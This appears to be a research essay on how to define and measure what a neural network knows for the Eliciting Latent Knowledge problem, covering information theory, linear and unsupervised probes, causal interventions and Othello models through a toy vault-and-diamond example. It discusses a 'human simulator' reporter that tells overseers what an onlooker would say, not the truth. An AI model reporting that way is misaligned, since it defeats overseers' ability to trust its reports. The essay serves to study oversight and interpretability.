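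Dretske argues that this does not make knowledge impossible, even though almost any instrument could go wrong, because talk of information always takes some conditions as fixed. The spring in a meter could suddenly behave like putty, but if we counted every such possibility, no signal would carry information. So the vault's owner can learn from the screen that the diamond is there only if a fake is not a possibility that counts. In an ordinary vault it might not count, but here it clearly does, given how the vault chooses its plans.

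Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If hearing that pattern causes you to believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. But if any knock would have convinced you, and someone else could have been at the door, your belief isn't knowledge, even though you heard the right pattern.

On this account, a belief requires an internal structure of a type that has acquired, through learning, the role of carrying certain information. The rock and the computer's case carry information but have no such structure, so they have no beliefs. Dretske compares this role to that of blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has made a mistake. A definition for ELK needs to allow for this kind of error. If the predictor misreads the plan and computes d = 1, the unit misrepresents the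 vault, because its role is to carry information about the diamond. The account also explains the sunken map, whose markings have their meaning whether or not anyone ever uses them to navigate.

Dretske also answers the objection about the data recorder. To recognize something as an apple, a system has to discard information about its size, colour and surroundings and keep the information that it is an apple. A computer that passed on everything it received would not recognize anything. On this account, losing information, which was a problem for the abstraction-layer definition, is essential to forming a concept.

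The account is weakest on how to determine which role a structure has acquired. Every sample of water that a child learns from also contains oxygen atoms, but Dretske says we can show that the child's concept is not *oxygen* by testing the child on rust and air. Yet when a child calls an airplane a bird, Dretske treats this as a mistake, not as evidence that the child's concept includes airplanes. It isn't obvious how to distinguish these cases in a network. If a unit is active for diamonds and for very good fakes, it may represent diamonds, in which case its response to the fakes is an error, or it may represent anything that looks like a diamond, in which case that response is correct. If training contained no fakes, the training data fit both readings.

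### From physical objects to neural networks

Some of Flint's counterexamples matter less for a neural network. Its activations already form something like a digital abstraction layer, because the values at one layer determine the values at the next without reference to electrons. We can therefore ignore the marks that photons leave on the chip. The encoded map is still a problem, because a person might not recognize a network's internal code. Self-knowledge is also still a problem, because activations always carry complete information about themselves, whether or not the model can report on them. The ship corresponds to a model that computes a fact and never uses it. A quirky model may do this with the mood of a review when it answers as Bob.

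The data recorder is the most serious case, because a theorem applies to it. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z is computed from Y alone. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

To prove it, we split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z)

I(X; Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. It is zero because Z was computed from Y. I(X; Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

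In the toy vault, X is the diamond D, and each stage of the predictor uses only the stage before it:

| Stage | Information about D |
|---|---|
| Starting state and plan | 1 bit |
| Units d and t | 1 bit |
| Sum d + t | 0.5 bits |
| Camera forecast C | 0.311 bits |

A sum of 0 means that the diamond is gone, and a sum of 2 means that it is present. But half the time the sum is 1, which leaves the two possibilities equally likely, so on average half a bit of uncertainty remains. The threshold then merges sums of 1 and 2, which loses more information.

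At no stage does the predictor gain information about the diamond. If having information were enough for knowing, a reporter might as well read the input. (The inequality takes the weights as fixed. Facts that the network learned in training, and which are not in the input, need separate treatment.)

The toy predictor loses information on the way, but standard language models generally keep all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that, for essentially all settings of the weights, different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token (the last piece of text in the prompt), and an algorithm can reconstruct the exact prompt from the activations. The information kept in the whole internal state therefore doesn't reveal what the model knows.

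The prompt and this state determine each other, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions and the two carry equal information about any fact. This also holds for a network with random weights. The amount of information in the state therefore cannot show whether a model has learned to work something out or has learned nothing.

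## Knowledge as what a simple decoder can read

A trained network and a random one may carry equal information about a fact, but the fact can be much easier to extract from the trained one. This suggests defining knowledge as what a limited decoder can extract from a state, rather than as all the information the state carries. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) motivates the idea with the example of intercepted messages. Encrypted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

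### Usable information

The definition starts from a class V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f takes a state x, or no state at all (written ∅), and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. If the true value is y, the decoder's log loss is log₂(1/f[x](y)). That is 0 if the decoder gave the truth probability 1, and 1 bit if it gave it probability 1/2. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that decoders in V can reach when they see X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

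I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues require that decoders in V be able to ignore the state, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can change depending on which variable is predicted from which, so its notation has an arrow. For example, anyone with a public key can compute the encrypted text from the plain text, but recovering the plain text is infeasible without the private key.

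Suppose an arm in the vault can move the diamond between the pedestal and a drawer. Let S = 1 if the diamond starts on the pedestal and K = 1 if the plan has the arm move it, where S and K are independent fair coin flips. The diamond ends up on the pedestal (D = 1) if exactly one of S and K is 1, so D = S XOR K. Equivalently, S = D XOR K, so we can think of S as the answer D encrypted with a random key K. Neither S nor K alone carries any information about D, but together they determine it, so the mutual information between D and the pair is 1 bit.

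Now let V be the usual linear probes, which compute a score aS + bK + c and turn it into a probability for D = 1 that is above 1/2 when the score is positive. The last column gives the scores for one such probe:

| S | K | D | S + K − 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/2 |

This probe gets three rows right, but in the bottom row it is wrong by three times the margin. On log loss, no choice of a, b and c does better than assigning D = 1 a probability of 1/2 in every row. The scores in the two rows where D = 1 add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores in the two rows where D = 0, so both pairs have the same average score, m. Because log loss is a convex function of the score, each pair's loss is at least what it would be if both its rows scored m. Moving m away from 0 raises the loss on one pair more than it lowers the loss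 on the other, so the best linear probe scores 0 in every row. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without seeing the state, so the usable information is 0.

Every linear probe also gets exactly 0.5 on the ranking score that Mallen and colleagues used for quirky models, which is the chance that a random true example outranks a random false one. Plain accuracy is misleading here because the probe in the table is right three times out of four.

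A slightly richer decoder that can also use the product SK can compute D, since D = S + K − 2SK. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested essentially this case with the two bits embedded in a 64-dimensional space. Linear probes had an accuracy of 0.501, and probes with products of coordinates had 1.000.

If the network's next layer computes a unit d = S XOR K, a linear probe can read D from that unit. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Usable information therefore violates the data processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage. Decrypting a message makes it more useful to the reader, even though the encrypted text already determined its content. Likewise, the vacuum cleaner gains usable information when it turns its recordings into a model of human psychology.

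However, limiting the decoder doesn't rule out every case it should. A sheet of paper with the starting state and the plan written on it no longer counts as knowing where the diamond is, at least if the decoder is linear, but a sheet with "the diamond is gone" written on it still does.

The result also depends on V. The pair (S, K) "knows" D if the decoder may multiply two coordinates, but not if it may only add them. Lee and Kondor give an argument for narrowing the choice of V. They prove that, under standard conditions, if two models give identical output scores for every input, their last-layer states differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. What a model knows shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems it uses, so the class of probes should be the same in all of them. Among classes with a finite number of adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, only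 the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. The argument doesn't determine which degree to use, and it covers only the last layer.

### What probing experiments take knowledge to be

Most experimenters use a linear probe and treat its success as knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, explicitly define a model as knowing whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear observer can predict the conclusion's validity from the model's activations, and as expressing this knowledge to the degree that a linear observer can predict the validity from the model's answer. *LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains by the average score that a linear probe gives to correct answers. The main alternative is to look only at outputs. According to Ye, Zhang and Wu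 (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, the most common definition is that a model has a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes on models working on math problems, some of them unsolvable. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, which they call knowledge, and the other predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable. The knowledge probe had ranking scores between 0.66 and 0.87 across seven models, and the other probe scored higher on every model.

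The knowledge probe is trained to predict the truth, not the model's opinion. If a model mistakes an unsolvable problem for a solvable one, training still rewards the probe for finding anything in the activations that points to "unsolvable", whether or not the model ever drew that conclusion. So we can't infer what the model mistakenly believed from a high score against true labels.

Researchers have worried since at least 2019 that a probe might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. ELMo cannot have learned these, so any success comes from the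 probe's ability to memorize. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective.

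Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) was an early criticism of this measure, arguing that the control task's random tagging looks nothing like natural language. The task gives a word such as "love" only one tag, although it is both a noun and a verb in English, and the best strategy for the task is pure memorization.

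### Probing without labels

Control tasks don't help an overseer who has no correct labels for the questions that matter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the logic of truth. They completed each question with both "Yes" and "No" and recorded the activations for the two versions. They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Then they trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, with the loss

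(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 1/2 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted for a bias towards one answer, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the most affected model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but this method's accuracy on that model stayed at about 83%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two sides means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

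They hoped that few features other than truth would be this consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) objected that the method can find other prominent features instead. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a person watching the camera would say that the diamond is there, the loss is exactly 0 if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The human simulator is therefore as consistent as the direct translator, and the probe may find either if both are linearly readable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which need not be true.

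Another objection from that period also applies to probes trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still no lie detector for language models* that truth probes have fundamental trouble with negation, paraphrase and generalization. For instance, a probe that responds to familiar combinations of words would score "Paris is not in France" as highly as "Paris is in France", and training only on sentences without "not" would never correct this. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirms that negation and a change of source material still cause probes to fail on medical questions, while a change in language style mostly does not.

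### Measuring hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines knowledge by ranking answers instead of classifying single statements, because a model may recognize a wrong answer as doubtful without knowing the right one. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible incorrect one. A scoring method assigns every answer a number, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The model knows the fact perfectly, relative to that method, if K = 1 for every way of phrasing the question. External methods may use only the probabilities of the model's outputs, while internal ones may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method yields a clearly higher average K than every external one.

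In one of their examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer got three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", got five right. A linear probe on the activations got all eight right.

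The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and tested three models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters each. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

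This is decent evidence that activations contain more than the three external methods could extract, but the comparison favours the probe, which had about 2,000 labelled questions to train on while the external methods had none. The definition also requires beating every external method, and some untested combination of output probabilities might close part of the gap.

Villuri and colleagues found much less hidden knowledge on a different task. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe had a ranking score of 0.96. Most of this information was also in the model's own output, since the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO", before it chose a word, had a ranking score of 0.89. The model always scored "YES" above "NO", but by a smaller margin for invalid conclusions.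 Moving the threshold for answering "YES" by an amount fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's ranking score was only 0.008 higher than the output's.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap, because adding a constant to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. But the tasks differ a lot, and recalling obscure facts may leave more information in the activations than checking a short argument does.

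Such probes may also not reflect the model's own knowledge. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so a probe could do well by detecting how hard a question was. On factual questions where two models differed, a probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but it had none in mathematics. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, likewise conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

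### When any answer can come first

Gekhman and colleagues require that nobody fit the scoring method to the fact under test. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, leave this condition out of their definition of latent knowledge, and the definition fails without it. Take a question x with correct answer y* and a set of candidate answers. Let h(y) be the activations, at some layer, after the model reads the question followed by answer y. By their definition, the model has latent knowledge of y* if it gives a different answer and there exist a layer and a linear functional φ (a weighted sum of the activations) such that

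φ(h(y*)) > φ(h(y)) for every other candidate y

The layer and the functional can differ for every question. Suppose first that the candidates are "yes" and "no", and the correct answer is "no". If the weights of φ are h(no) − h(yes), then φ(h(no)) − φ(h(yes)) is the squared length of that difference, which is positive unless the two states are identical. Standard language models almost never give two prompts the same state, so a suitable φ exists. Reversing the sign of φ ranks "yes" above "no".

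With four candidates, φ has to satisfy three inequalities, one for each wrong answer. It does so if it solves the three equations φ(h(y*) − h(y)) = 1. Park and colleagues report 4,096 activations per layer, so these are three equations in 4,096 unknowns. They have a solution whenever the three difference vectors are linearly independent, which is the case unless the four states happen to lie in a single plane. The argument doesn't depend on y* being correct, so the same construction yields another φ that ranks any chosen wrong answer first.

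So a model that gets the question wrong almost always meets the definition, as would a random network. In the extreme, the definition counts a model as having more latent knowledge when it knows less.

Requiring a single layer and functional for all questions improves the definition, but the number of questions has to be large. One of the paper's benchmarks has 817 questions. With four candidates each, φ would have to satisfy 817 × 3 = 2,451 inequalities, which is still fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. If the difference vectors are independent, one functional can rank the correct answer first in every question, and another can do the same for an answer picked at random from each question.

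The functional therefore has to succeed on questions that played no part in choosing it. A functional fitted to random answers would then do no better than guessing, as in a control task. (The published MechELK algorithm doesn't meet this standard. It takes the correct answer as an input, uses it to choose a direction in which to push the activations, and counts a success if the correct answer comes out.)

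Usable information has the same weakness when there are few situations. If we pass S and K through a few dozen nonlinear units with random weights, the four rows of the XOR table will almost certainly produce linearly independent activation patterns. A linear probe can then fit any labeling of the four rows, including the correct values of D. The random layer has created a full bit of usable information, though nobody trained it to locate the diamond.

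Success on new questions still doesn't determine what a functional tracks. In the first toy predictor, for example, both d and "d or t" are linearly readable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in language models, where a probe for truth may track the answer the instructions prescribe. Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal this, so the test needs cases where the true answer and the prescribed answer differ.

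It is also unclear how wide a range of questions one functional should cover. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found that in two small models, the direction separating correct from incorrect answers to science questions is nearly at right angles to the one for questions about common misconceptions. If knowing required one functional for both, a model could count as not knowing things that a separate probe for each subject reads easily.

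A linear limit can also be too strict, because the network itself can decode nonlinearly. If a layer stores S and K and the next layer computes their XOR, D, the network can obtain D as easily as a probe with product terms can. By the linear definition, the network doesn't know D at the earlier layer, even though its next step may depend on D.

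## Knowledge as information the computation uses

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) give an example from BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing*. A linear probe on BERT's last layer can tell whether a word begins a phrase. It is right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information from the layer, BERT predicted words as well as before.

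The next candidate definition therefore requires the model to use the information. This excludes the sheet of paper with "the diamond is gone" written on it, because any decoder can read the sentence but nothing in the paper depends on it. Experimenters test what a network uses through interventions, in which they change an internal state by hand and observe the effect on the output.

### The causal criterion

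*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. Activations represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, if the network uses this information for its task, and if they could in principle misrepresent Z. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

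The first condition holds if some probe predicts Z well on new inputs. The other two require an edit. Let h be the activations on one input, a(h) the edited activations, and g(h) the probabilities that a probe assigns to the values of Z. Nobody knows how the later layers decode Z, so Harding considers every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for them. An erasing edit has to make all of these probes less certain,

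H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, and has to leave probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information on that input. A correcting edit instead moves the probes towards the true value of Z, and if the output improves, the activations had misrepresented Z. For example, BERT might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. In that case, changing the mark to "noun" and nothing else should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

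A worse output is weak evidence of use, because almost any damage to a network makes its output worse. It is more convincing if the output changes in a specific way that Z predicts. Harding's framework also covers edits towards any chosen value of Z, which leads to a stricter criterion. A state represents Z for a model if

1. it carries information about Z,
2. changing it to encode another value of Z changes the model's behaviour as that change in Z would warrant, and
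3. it can be wrong about Z, in which case the model behaves as if Z had the encoded value.

### Two predictors with the same forecasts

Take the vault in which an arm can move the diamond between the pedestal and a drawer, so that D = S XOR K, and let the plan also settle whether a fake goes up (T). As before, the first predictor forecasts a diamond on screen (C = 1) if d + t exceeds 1/2. Flipping d by hand has these effects:

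| D | T | Forecast | Forecast with d flipped | What the camera would show if D were different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so d meets the second condition.

The second predictor is a lookup table. It has eight units, one for each combination of S, K and T, and exactly one of them is 1 on any input. Each unit's output weight is the correct forecast for its combination, which is 0 for the two combinations with neither diamond nor fake and 1 for the other six. The predictor forecasts C = 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 1/2, so it always makes the same forecast as the first predictor. A linear probe can read D perfectly from both predictors. In the lookup table, the probe only has to add up the four units for which S and K differ.

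But no single direction in the lookup table works as d does. Suppose we want adding some vector to the activations to mean "the diamond is there" and subtracting it to mean "the diamond is gone". Adding the vector changes the weighted sum by a fixed amount m, which must exceed 1/2 to change the forecast when neither the diamond nor the fake is present. But when both are present, subtracting the vector lowers the sum from 1 to 1 − m, which is less than 1/2, so the predictor wrongly forecasts an empty pedestal even though the fake would still be up. The first predictor avoids this problem because its sum is 2 when both are present.

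An experimenter could still get the right forecasts from the lookup table by switching one unit off and another on, but this also changes the recorded value of S or K, which amounts to giving the predictor a different input. The criterion therefore depends on limiting the permitted edits, because causal matching becomes trivial when mappings are unrestricted.

The two predictors also show why outputs cannot establish what information a computation uses. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes the same point with a driver, Maha, who has to fetch her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or kept turning right.

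Yetman drops the condition about misrepresentation, because whether a state leads to success also depends on how the system uses it. A driver who stays on the highways can get around Toronto with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round reliably gets lost. Yetman requires only that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to Z, and that the state help cause that behaviour.

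The toy vault supports part of this objection. In the earlier case, the predictor misreads the plan and computes d = 1 and t = 0 instead of the reverse, but its forecast is right by luck. Correcting d alone makes the forecast wrong, and correcting both units leaves it unchanged. Harding's test therefore detects no misrepresentation, although both units are wrong. The third condition as stated above does better here, because the predictor behaves as if the diamond were there and the fake were not. The condition therefore allows for mistakes, as ELK requires.

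### Erasing, patching and steering

Elazar and colleagues call their erasure method amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for the property on the activations, remove the directions the probe relies on, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer, then pass the edited activations to the rest of the model.

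The method needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to show how much any removal reduces performance. The other gives the true label back to the model and retrains its final step. If performance recovers, the missing label accounts for the reduction.

| Removed from BERT's last layer | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
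|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 94% | – |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

The result for part of speech is good evidence that BERT uses this information, especially as giving the part-of-speech labels back restored accuracy to 97%. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing the same number of random directions does nearly as much harm. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on the property. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which an erasure test would miss because it only detects what the network uses after the erasure.

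Erasure can also remove too little or too much. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe can still recover a property after erasure has removed every linear trace of it. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that it is often impossible to ensure that an edit changes only the intended property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) adds the reverse test, which keeps only the directions the probes selected and erases all others.

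In patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in Z, copies the activations at one location from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the difference in Z. In the toy vault, copying d from a run with a diamond into a run with neither diamond nor fake changes the forecast from 0 to 1. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compares patching with probing on a task about the logical relation between sentences. Patching was far more selective than the probes, identifying only a few locations where the information affected the output. However, patching assumes that the second run represents Z correctly, which is often what the experimenter wants to find out.

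Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, so that they encode a different value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) extends the erasure procedure in this way. The experimenters changed whether BERT's activations marked a word as part of a relative clause, then checked whether BERT chose a singular or plural verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the resulting changes in verb choice as consistent with English grammar and counts such experiments as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax.

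### The board in Othello networks

The classic experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained the model with one of the four possible opening moves excluded from the training games, then tested it on games with all four openings. The rate was 0.02%, which is hard to explain if the network was looking up games it had seen.

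Nonlinear probes classified the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and checked the network's top predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. They counted missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The predictions had on average 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the edits rule out the possibility that the probe computed the board state from information the network never uses.

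Linear probes for disc colour had seemed to fail, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained with these labels was up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a single direction to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The colour of a disc is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so a linear probe for colour faces the same problem as one that has to read D from S and K. The network would hardly know the colours by the linear definition, but it does represent the board by the causal criterion.

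### Recent tests on language models

The same tests apply to the directions behind Xiros and colleagues' two probes. One probe predicts whether a math problem is solvable ("knowledge"), and the other predicts whether the model will treat it as solvable ("verbalization"). The directions overlap only partly, with a cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.65 (1 would mean the same direction). Prompts also affect the two readings differently. In the Gemma model, when the prompt described an unsolvable problem as very likely unsolvable, the verbalization reading changed alone in 55% of cases and the knowledge reading changed alone in 8%.

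Steering gave mixed results. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, steering along either direction made the model call many solvable problems unsolvable, which it did about 1% of the time without steering. Xiros and colleagues regard this as a harmful side effect. But under the causal criterion, we would expect it if the direction encodes "this problem is unsolvable". Strong steering may also just disrupt the model. To avoid the effect, they steered only when the knowledge probe indicated that a problem was unsolvable. This worked better, but it does not show that the model uses the probed information on its own, because the experimenters themselves made the answer depend on the probe's reading.

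In Gemma and Llama models, steering shifted the internal readings but did not measurably change how often the model declared a problem unsolvable. Xiros and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sanyal and colleagues in which steering along a solvability direction did not change final answers. In these cases, there is evidence that the models carry the information, but no evidence that they use it to decide whether to answer.

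Park and colleagues build a causal test into their method MechELK. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, to find candidate directions. For a direction v and the correct answer y\*, the causal knowledge score is

[P(y\* | h + εv) − P(y\* | h − εv)] / 2ε

with ε = 0.1. They count a direction as genuine knowledge if its score exceeds 0.15. On one benchmark, leaving out this step lowered the rate of correct answers from 82.3% to 76.1% and raised the rate of false positives from 12.7% to 24.3%.

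The score measures only whether a push makes the correct answer more likely, and the causal criterion requires more than that. Suppose a model has no information about the diamond and outputs "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its activation along some direction. If z is always 0, the model outputs "yes" half the time. Pushing z to 0.1 and −0.1 gives probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475, so the score is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, well above the threshold. If the correct answer is "no", the opposite direction gets the same score, so the model counts as knowing the answer whichever answer is correct. The first condition excludes this case because a z that is always 0 carries no information about D.

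### Information in reserve

In the bottom row of the toy table, where the diamond is gone and the fake is up, flipping d does not change the forecast. If the predictor knows only the information it uses on the input in question, it does not know that the diamond is gone, as criterion 7 also implied. This is bad for ELK because the overseer most needs an honest answer in this row.

A definition can instead require that the computation use the information across a range of inputs. Unit d meets this requirement because it would have changed the forecast if the fake had been down, and later steps treat it the same way in every row. Yetman defends a version of this view. Harding defines representation relative to a task, but Yetman ties it to all behaviour related to the property, because a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. On this version, a quirky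 model that answers as Bob can know the true mood of a review, provided that the same state drives its answers when it responds as Alice. Patching between the Alice and Bob prompts could test whether the state is shared.

The range needs a limit, though, because with enough retraining a network could use almost any information in its activations. It seems reasonable to vary the inputs and questions but keep the weights fixed, since retraining produces a different model.

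### Backup pathways

Suppose a predictor has two copies of d and forecasts a diamond if t or either copy is 1. In the row with neither diamond nor fake, setting one copy to 1 changes the forecast. In the row with a diamond and no fake, setting one copy to 0 has no effect, because the other copy is still 1. An experimenter who tried only the second edit would conclude that the predictor does not use the information.

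Something like this happens in the Othello network. When Li and colleagues changed a square at only one layer, the next layer changed it back, so they edited five layers in a row. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They found that in the second half of a game the network often settles on the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the whole board correctly, which suggests a shortcut that does not need the full board. But editing the board late in the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

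One remedy is to edit every copy at once, but that requires knowing where the copies are. Harding suggests measuring the effect on the next layer's provisional output, before later layers can compensate. Even with these remedies, a state with no measured effect may still be used. The result for Gemma and Llama therefore leaves open whether the models use solvability information in some other way.

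### States the network never enters

An edit can also create activations that no input would produce. Erasing d by setting it to its average, 1/2, gives the toy predictor a value it never computes. The predictor's behavior then depends on how its threshold happens to treat that value, and a large network may behave strangely for similar reasons. Controls with random directions and small edits both help. Patching a whole layer at least uses activations that occur on some real input.

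The best reply is to test for the specific change that Z predicts. A disrupted network might make more errors, but it is unlikely to list exactly the moves that are legal on a different board. Li and colleagues tested this on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network applies something like the rules of the game to the edited board. Disruption is harder to rule out in erasure experiments, because they usually test only whether performance falls.

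### Predicting what someone will say

A state can affect a model's answers and still represent something other than what an experimenter thinks it does. Suppose a language model learns from what onlookers write about the vault, and has a unit b that is 1 if an onlooker will say that the diamond is there. As long as no fake is up, b equals D, and flipping b changes the model's answer to "Is the diamond there?" in the way a real change in D would warrant. When the diamond is gone and the fake is up, b is still 1. An experimenter who thinks b represents whether the diamond is there will record this as a misrepresentation, and setting b to 0 even makes the model's answer true. But b correctly represents what the onlooker would say. The third condition allows for error, which makes it easier to mistake the human simulator's variable for the direct translator's.

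Yetman points out that a state can correlate most directly with one thing and still carry information about another. Cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects. What a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it, which suggests a test. The model would also forecast the reading of a scale under the pedestal, on which a fake image weighs nothing. If the state represents the diamond, flipping it should change the forecasts of both the scale's reading and the onlooker's words. If it represents only what the onlooker will say, the forecast for the scale should stay the same. A model that produces only text could instead predict what an engineer reading the scale would write.

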